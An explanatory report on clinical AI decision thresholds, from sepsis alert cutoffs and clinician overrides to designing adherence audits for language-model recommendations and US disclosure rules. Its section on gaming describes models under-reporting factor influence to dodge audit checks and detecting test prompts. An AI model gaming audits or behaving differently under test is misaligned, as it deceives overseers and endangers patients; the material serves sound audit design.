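Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of all visits in that study and in 10% of admissions from the emergency department. The best-balanced cutoff was 9 for all visits and 18 for the admissions. Choosing cutoffs by this rule therefore meant treating a missed case as about 33 times as bad as a false alarm for all visits but 9 times as bad for the admissions, only because sepsis was more common among the admissions.

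Hospitals also choose cutoffs to limit alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team set the new tool's cutoff at 0.05 to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below the target of 80%.

This can be a reasonable choice. False alarms take up nurses' time and make the next alert easier to ignore, and both harms belong in H. The right cutoff also depends on what follows the alert. A bedside check does less harm to a well patient than a course of antibiotics, so it justifies a lower threshold. When researchers criticised version 1 in 2021, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cutoff suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net" (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests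 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

A fixed quota of alerts makes the threshold depend on the other patients. If a team can review 20 patients a day, the twentieth-riskiest might have an 8% risk in a quiet week and a 15% risk during an influenza outbreak. A patient with a 12% risk would get a review in the quiet week but not during the outbreak. A hospital that works this way should document the quota instead of claiming a fixed threshold.

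The latest evidence on Epic's sepsis model favours version 2, but that version still produces many false alarms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in March 2026, pooled studies of the model that used cutoffs of 5, 6 and 8, and found an area under the curve of only 0.65. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models. Version 2 scored 0.82 to 0.92 in the four-system study, but staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms are given little weight.

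A May 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, is more favourable. After one health system began showing the scores to clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted would have died without them. A one-third reduction in deaths among all inpatients is a large effect to attribute to a sepsis alert. The scores had been visible for only four months, and sepsis was also less common in that period, so the patients may have been healthier in ways the prediction did not account for. The comparison also cannot show whether a different cutoff would have saved more lives.

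### Overrides and muted alerts

An alert usually leaves the decision to a clinician, so the threshold of the whole service, software and staff together, can differ from the one in the code. Suppose the software alerts at a 10% risk, and doctors treat 20% of flagged patients whose risk is 12%, half of those whose risk is 25%, and 90% of those whose risk is 50%. The service's operative threshold is then 25%, the risk at which half of patients are treated. If the doctors instead dismissed 60% of alerts whatever the risk, and treated nobody without an alert, the chance of treatment would never reach one half, so the service would have no threshold.

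The clearest measurements of how often doctors override alerts come from drug alerts. Doctors in one emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. They overrode 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so the overrides were at least somewhat selective. Override rates also vary by specialty. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a rule that warns about painkillers for patients with certain gene variants. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112. The same rule therefore led to quite different prescribing, although rheumatologists may have had better reasons to continue a drug.

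Doctors may override an alert without disagreeing with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and the most common reason was that they planned to measure the pressure again. An auditor who counted those overrides as refusals to treat would set the service's threshold too high.

A drop in dismissals also does not guarantee a change in treatment. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports on two emergency departments that added a language model to read clinical notes and refine uncertain sepsis predictions. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, but the time to antibiotics did not change significantly.

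The effect of overrides on patients is harder to measure. At five hospitals that used a different sepsis alert, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed fastest when sepsis was obvious or the ward was well staffed.

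Clinicians also treat patients without an alert. In the two Texas emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the software's cutoff had little to do with who got antibiotics. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, staff treated 3,180 without any alert from version 1, and half of those who did have an alert got it only after sepsis had begun.

Some hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting repeats. A patient who triggers an alert with a score of 26 in the morning may then trigger none when the score reaches 40 in the afternoon. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, more useful alerts.

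### A score from a yes-or-no answer

The same approach can work with a language model that answers only yes or no. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, asked models that read both images and text whether a medical image showed a particular finding. They took the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next token and calculated

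Score = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

A model that always outputs the more likely word acts on a cutoff of 0.5 for every finding. The researchers used separate images to choose the cutoff with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows results for three chest X-ray findings from MedGemma 27B, a model trained on medical data.

| Finding | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | Chosen cutoff | Sensitivity / specificity at chosen cutoff |
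|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0% / 100% | 0.005 | 94.5% / 69.6% |
| Fluid around the lung | 70.0% / 90.0% | 0.072 | 85.0% / 79.2% |
| Tubes, wires or other devices | 99.4% / 10.8% | 0.899 | 74.0% / 81.9% |

At the default cutoff, the model called every image abnormal, although its scores separated normal images from abnormal ones well (area under the curve of 0.92). For 11 of 13 findings, the chosen cutoff was below 0.5. The prompt's instruction to answer "no" when the evidence was indeterminate may partly explain these low cutoffs.

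The chosen cutoffs are best only for the ratio of harm between a missed case and a false alarm that the balancing rule implies. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have fluid around the lung, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.072 finds 15 more cases and adds 97 false alarms, so it helps only if a missed case is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that weighs these errors differently from the rule should choose a different cutoff from the same scores.

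Moving the cutoff cannot fix a model's poor ranking of patients. On eye images, MedGemma 27B's glaucoma scores ranked patients no better than chance. On chest X-rays, though, the token score ranked patients better than a probability the model wrote as text, with average areas under the curve of 0.82 and 0.74. The token score took under a tenth of a second per decision.

Companies now sell models built for this purpose. One, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. Wienholt and colleagues cite a test on 37 datasets in which Jev ranked cases well but 0.5 was a poor cutoff. They recommend choosing the cutoff locally, much as Yamin and colleagues did for triage.

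### Conversations and explanations

An external cutoff suits one decision with two options, such as whether to flag an X-ray. Each further option adds a cutoff, so the four levels of care in the ChatGPT Health study would need three cutoffs. The right threshold can also depend on other diseases the patient may have. If a patient with a possible embolism may also have a bleeding ulcer, the right threshold for anticoagulants depends on the probability of the ulcer, so a single fixed number in the software is not enough.

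In a conversation, the model also chooses what to ask next. Every possible question is a test with its own testing threshold, and nobody could write cutoffs for them all. A cutoff for embolism also has no effect if the software never requests an embolism score. A hospital could still run a separate check alongside the conversation for a few dangerous decisions, such as whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

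Applying the cutoff outside the model can also make the model's explanations unreliable. With a cutoff of 0.072, the software flags fluid around the lung on an image that scores 0.2, even though the model itself answers "no". If a doctor asks the model to explain the alert, it may describe a clear image or make up reasons for a finding it scored as unlikely. Having the model reason before it answers may not help, since Wienholt and colleagues expect that reasoning would skew the yes-or-no probabilities, and a cutoff chosen without it might no longer fit. A safer design would be to have the software state the score, the cutoff and the hospital's reason for choosing it, and have the model describe only what is in the image.

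## How to design and run an adherence audit

A hospital that lets a language model make the recommendation itself needs an adherence audit. A team independent of the developer can run one if it can send cases to the system and read the answers. Researchers have used most of the steps in the table, but none of the studies described here applied them all to one clinical system.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
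| Record the reported threshold and the pass mark before testing | Partly used: Yamin and colleagues asked models for cost ratios, and Moon set pass marks in advance |
| Concentrate cases near the threshold | Proposal for language models |
| Ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations | Used: Yamin and colleagues did this in all three of their studies |
| Repeat each question | Used: five times per case in the tests of stated probabilities by Yamin and colleagues |
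| Vary the wording and irrelevant patient details | Used: Smolin and Wilder varied the wording, and the triage study by Yamin and colleagues varied race, sex and other details |
| Instruct the system to use several thresholds | Used: Smolin and Wilder, Moon and the triage study |
| Include decisions about testing | Proposal for language models; researchers have done it with clinicians |
| Run the audit again after each model update | Proposal |

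### Before the first case

The team first writes down the reported threshold, the event whose probability it refers to and the action it governs, along with the model version, reasoning setting and system prompt. If the documentation and the model give different thresholds, the team should test both. Some systems will report no threshold. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues recommend that such a system ask the user how to weigh the two errors, or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. The team can record whether it does either.

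The team should also decide in advance what will count as a pass, because statistical significance is a poor criterion. In Moon's test with supplied probabilities, the small models' average score was 0.037 out of 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.039. That interval excludes zero, so the result would have counted as a success if significance were the only criterion. But Moon had already decided that an upper bound below 0.10 would be a clear negative result. Moon also stored a digital fingerprint of the plan before the main run, though an outside timestamp covers only part of the record. An audit team can remove doubt about when it wrote its plan by depositing the plan with a third party.

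### Choosing the cases

Patients at 1% or 80% risk reveal little about whether a system's threshold is 10% or 15%, because both thresholds lead to the same decision for them. Most cases should therefore have odds of disease between half and double the odds at the reported threshold. For a threshold of 10%, that means probabilities between 5.3% and 18.2%.

The team selects vignettes using the system's own elicited probabilities, so it has to collect these for a large pool before it can pick the vignettes in the target range. A model's stated probability can change when the team repeats the question, so a vignette that gets 10% once may average 20%. The team should therefore use one set of answers to choose the vignettes and analyse a fresh set for the same vignettes.

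The operative threshold may also lie outside the chosen range. If the cases range from 5% to 18% and a system reports a threshold of 10% but acts on one of 31%, it will treat few of the patients, and the regression will have to estimate the threshold by extrapolating beyond the data. A pilot of perhaps 50 cases spread from 1% to 90% would show roughly where the decisions change, and the team could then add more cases there.

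*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, similarly recommends that when a hospital sets a cutoff, clinicians who did not write the care pathway review a sample with extra cases near the cutoff. It suggests a few hundred cases per pathway and hospital unit, which it describes as a working minimum rather than a validated sample size.

### Asking the questions

Asking a model for its probability and its decision in separate conversations adds noise, while asking for both in one conversation lets the first answer influence the second. Smolin and Wilder used a design that could solve both problems. They had a model reason about a case without committing to a number, then continued from that reasoning many times, with a different question each time. The answers shared the same reasoning but could not influence one another. Probabilities and decisions generally predicted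 each other better when they followed the same reasoning. However, asking a model to think about likelihood first may make it more consistent than it is in ordinary use, so an audit should also include plain decision questions.

When the team rewords a case or adds an irrelevant detail, it should check that the edit changed the text. A failed edit leaves both versions of the case identical, which makes the system look stable. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines how checks on benchmarks go wrong, reports that the share of edits that silently did nothing ranged from 0 to 83%, and it sets a limit of 20% for that share.

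Free-text answers need a coding rule, because "Go to the emergency department if it gets worse" could count as a referral or not. In a random sample of replies from Moon's study, an automatic grader that matched set phrases and known answers agreed with the human-checked labels 83.8% of the time, while a language model grader agreed 97.1% of the time. For one model tested, the rule for recognising a refusal accounted for 0.273 of a 0.309 difference between two versions of its score. Clinicians should label a sample of the audit's answers without knowing which system or prompt produced them.

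Some answers will be unusable. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases for which software could read all 16 of a model's answers. That was at least 95.8% of the kidney-screening cases for every model, but only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's cases in the werewolf game. If unreadable answers are more common in hard cases, dropping them makes a system look better than it is. An audit should publish the share of unreadable answers and recalculate adherence counting them all as departures.

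### Decisions about testing

For each patient, the team can ask what the system would do if no test were available and what it would do if one were. The vignette should give the test's sensitivity, specificity and harm. The team can use the same elicited probability for both questions.

For the test in the first section, the treatment threshold was 9%, the testing threshold 1.6% and the test-treatment threshold 45%. At a 5% risk, the system should withhold treatment if the test is unavailable and order the test if it is available. At 20%, it should treat if the test is unavailable and order the test if it is available. At 60%, it should treat in both situations.

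If a system makes a series of decisions, the audit needs to check each one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) calculates the share of cases with an acceptable final diagnosis in which the system made at least one unsafe decision along the way. An adherence audit could likewise count the cases in which the final treatment fits the reported threshold but an earlier testing decision does not.

### After an update

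*ClinGuard* treats a new model as invalidating the earlier baseline, so the team should repeat the audit after each update. The team can borrow a method from *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which examines how training on feedback affects a model's probabilities. The study tests each version of a model with both the original model's threshold and one chosen for that version. If an updated clinical model does badly with the old threshold but well with a new one, its probabilities have changed scale but are still informative. If it does badly with both, a new threshold is not enough to fix the problem.

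### What to measure

The fitted curve gives the operative threshold and the slope. The difference between the operative and reported thresholds is best expressed in logits:

Threshold gap = logit(operative threshold) − logit(reported threshold)

A system that reports a threshold of 10% but acts at 31% has a gap of 1.4 in log-odds, so it requires odds of disease four times as high as it reports. Measuring the gap in percentage points would hide how much more a small change matters at low thresholds.

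Suppose that this system has a slope of 2 and the team tests it on cases spread evenly, in logits, between half and double the odds at 10%. The system treats hardly anyone in this range, so its decisions will match the reported rule for 97% of the patients below 10% but only 12% of those above. The combined figure is about 54%, which could be mistaken for guessing. A system that never treated anybody would score 50%. The team should therefore report adherence near the threshold separately for patients above and below it.

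A shallow slope reduces adherence even if the operative threshold is right. When the odds are double the threshold odds, a system with a slope of 5 follows the rule 97% of the time, while one with a slope of 2 follows it only 80% of the time.

An overall adherence rate can hide poor adherence in harder cases. If 90% of patients are easy cases, and a system follows its rule for 99% of them but only 60% of the rest, its overall rate is about 95%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a similar problem in a real system that extracts social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

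A sample with many hard cases instead makes the overall rate too low. If 200 of 300 test cases are near the threshold, the same system, with its true rate of 95%, has a raw adherence rate of 73%. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the 95%. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses this correction in an audit of software that matches patients to clinical trials. The audit drew about a quarter of its sample from each of four groups, although one group made up 82.1% of all the cases and another 4.0%.

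To measure reversals, the team instructs the system to use several thresholds and counts the patients it treats at, say, 20% but not at 10%. Some reversals are noise. If a system treats a patient half the time whatever the instruction, a quarter of the pairs of decisions for that patient will be reversals. The team can estimate this noise by asking twice at the same threshold and counting how often the system treats the second time but not the first.

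The extra term c × z in the regression measures the effect of a feature that the stated probability leaves out, such as an anchoring remark. The feature moves the operative threshold by −c/b logits, so a reader can compare its effect directly with the threshold gap. A team might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the threshold gap to lie within 0.3 logits of zero. For a reported threshold of 10%, this would allow operative thresholds from 7.6% to 13%.

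### What the departures cost

An adherence rate counts every departure equally, but leaving a patient at 40% risk untreated is much worse than leaving one at 11%. Net benefit, which researchers have also calculated for Epic's sepsis model, accounts for the harm of each kind of error:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of sick patients treated, FP is the number of well patients treated, n is the total number of patients, and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Moon's main score for the general-knowledge questions has the same form, with correct and wrong answers in place of sick and well patients.

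Suppose that following a 10% threshold would mean treating 90 sick and 200 well patients in every 1,000, but the system treats 70 sick and 80 well. Following the threshold gives a net benefit of 0.068, while the system's decisions give 0.061. The loss is equivalent to leaving about seven more sick patients per 1,000 untreated without treating any fewer well patients.

That loss depends on the reported threshold being right. The system misses 20 more cases than the rule but avoids 120 false alarms, so its decisions are better if a missed case is less than six times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold above about 14%. An audit can show this by reporting results for several cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, does so for seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, chosen in advance. It measures the average decision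 cost, (FP + cost ratio × FN) / n, where FN is the number of missed cases. For a given cost ratio, this ranks systems in the same order as net benefit.

Both measures require knowing who was sick. The Bradley-Terry study instead prices a wrong decision by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. An auditor with well-calibrated probabilities can do the same. In units of net benefit, the expected loss from one departure is:

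Expected loss = |p − t| / (1 − t)

With a 10% threshold, leaving a patient at 40% risk untreated loses 15 times as much expected benefit as leaving one at 12% untreated. Among 1,000 patients, the system with 95% adherence departs from its rule for 40 near the threshold and 9 elsewhere. If the 40 are on average 4 percentage points from the threshold, their combined expected loss is equivalent to 1.8 true positives. If the 9 are untreated patients at 60% risk, the loss is equivalent to 5. Cases near the threshold are the best for locating it, but an audit also needs easy cases far from the threshold, where a mistake can do the most harm.

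### How many cases

For an expected adherence rate r and a margin of error d, the number of independent cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is about:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

If the team expects the system to follow its rule 95% of the time and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points, it needs 203 cases. If the system turns out to follow the rule only 60% of the time, 203 cases give a margin of about 7 points, and a 3-point margin would require about 1,020. The team should count only cases near the threshold toward these totals, since a sample of 200 ordinary patients might include only 20 of them.

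Two hundred cases centred on the operative threshold would also locate it fairly well if the system is consistent. For a threshold of 10%, the confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 11% with a slope of 2, but from about 6% to 16% with a slope of 0.5.

Variants of one vignette are not independent, so a team that uses m versions of each vignette must multiply the number of answers it would need from independent cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same vignette. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, this triples the requirement to about 610 answers from 122 vignettes. Repeating a question has the same effect. If the team calculates confidence intervals by resampling, it should therefore resample whole vignettes. Yamin and colleagues resampled cases in their triage study, and if they treated variants of the same scenario as separate cases,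 their intervals are probably too narrow.

### Gaming and behaviour under test

How an auditor chooses what to check can change what a system reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. The auditor can check only some of these reports, and does so by changing the relevant part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. Choosing to check the parts that the model calls important rewards it for under-reporting their influence.

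Suppose that changing one fact alters the answer half the time, so an accurate report of its influence is 0.5. The score deducts the squared difference between the reported and measured influence. With only three trials the measurement is noisy, so a model that reports 0.5 still loses 0.083 on average when the auditor checks that fact. If the auditor uses the reports to choose which facts to check, a model that reports 0 can avoid the check and lose nothing. If the auditor chooses facts without regard to the reports, a model that reports 0 loses 0.33 on average when that fact is checked, so reporting 0.5 gives the better score.

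In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an agent that maximised its score suppressed 36.9% of the factors when the choice of which factors to check depended on its reports, and none when it did not. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report restored honesty in about 98% of cases. Five language models behaved much like the simulated agent when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, but adapted far less when they had to work out the incentive themselves.

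Those reports were about influences rather than thresholds, but an adherence audit has the same weakness. If the team tests only the diseases for which a system reports a threshold, or only the patient details it reports using, a system that reports none will pass without being tested. Concentrating cases near the reported threshold also makes the test depend on the report. The team should therefore choose some diseases, details and probabilities without looking at the report. Choosing 10% this way was enough in the simulations, but nobody has established the right share for thresholds.

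A model may also act differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity distinguished test prompts from prompts in ordinary use in all six models studied, with an area under the curve above 0.7. This does not show that the models change their decisions, and the activity may only reflect differences in how the two kinds of prompt are written. Because a tidy vignette followed by a lettered list of options looks like a test, the team can also send some cases through the live system, with its usual prompt and in the format of the hospital's own records, and compare the operative thresholds with those from the vignettes.

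The team should keep its cases secret, because a developer who has seen them could tune a model to them. The team can reuse some cases to compare versions of the model and replace the rest. *Auditing the Audit* lists protection against gaming and an institution to take responsibility among the things its own checks would still need before practical use.

### Auditing from live records

Records of live use show what a system recommends for real patients. The team can measure adherence without patient outcomes if it has each case as the system received it, the system's recommendation and an elicited probability. If the system gives no probabilities in normal use, the team can send the stored case to the same model version in a new conversation and ask for one. The team should compare the probability with the system's recommendation rather than the clinician's final decision, which also reflects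 the clinician's own threshold.

Live records cannot replace vignettes entirely, because patients whose notes contain stigmatising language may differ from other patients in many ways. In a vignette, the team can change the language and keep everything else the same.

Net benefit is harder to measure from records. The formula uses outcomes only for patients who received treatment, but those outcomes can be unclear. A patient who takes anticoagulants and never has a clot may have been well all along, or the drug may have worked. Comparing the system's decisions with its reported rule also requires outcomes for patients the system left untreated but the rule would have treated. Many of them never have a definitive test, and assuming that none of them had the disease would make the system's departures from the rule look harmless.

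The chest X-ray study dealt with this by counting patients who returned with pneumonia within ten days. The team could instead follow up a random sample. Suppose a system leaves 710 of 1,000 patients untreated, and the team follows up 71 of them and finds one who was sick. Each sampled patient represents ten, so the estimate is ten missed cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost none to about 54. A better plan is to follow up every untreated patient whose stated probability was above the reported threshold, since these are the departures that matter here, and a random share of the rest. The team can then weight the results, as *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* does with the physician-reviewed sample it uses to correct an automated judge's errors.

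Clinicians' reviews can substitute for missing outcomes, but they do not always settle a case. In the audit of trial-matching software, a clinician reviewed 15 cases a second time and found 10 ambiguous. *ClinGuard* recommends keeping such disagreements on record as evidence that the rule is not specific enough.

A hospital may also want to catch errors as they happen. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for choosing which decisions an expert should review, so that over time no more than a set share of errors goes uncaught. The guarantee holds even if the system's confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the expert is always right. The reviewed decisions would be a skewed sample for an adherence audit, so the hospital should add some randomly chosen decisions.

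### What US rules require

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to disclose 31 items of information about the software's predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, calls these items "source attributes". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. In a letter about ONC's plan to remove the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

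According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes cover who built and paid for a tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how its developer maintains it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the tool's output and unsuitable uses. Neither summary mentions a decision threshold or a cost ratio. A developer could disclose one under output or intended use, but could also describe a sepsis alert at length without giving the risk at which it fires.

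Even this requirement is about to end. ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and settled on removing 14, but the final version still eliminates the source attributes, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The source attributes are therefore still mandatory in early December.

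Device law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition, quoted in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A threshold is arguably part of that basis, but the condition does not mention thresholds. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, which could affect emergency triage. The law firm adds that the guidance does not address AI or tools for patients.

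Neither the source attributes nor this condition requires anyone to test whether a system acts on the threshold it reports. A hospital can use its purchase contract to ask for such a test, a written threshold for each decision, notice of every model update and permission to repeat the audit.
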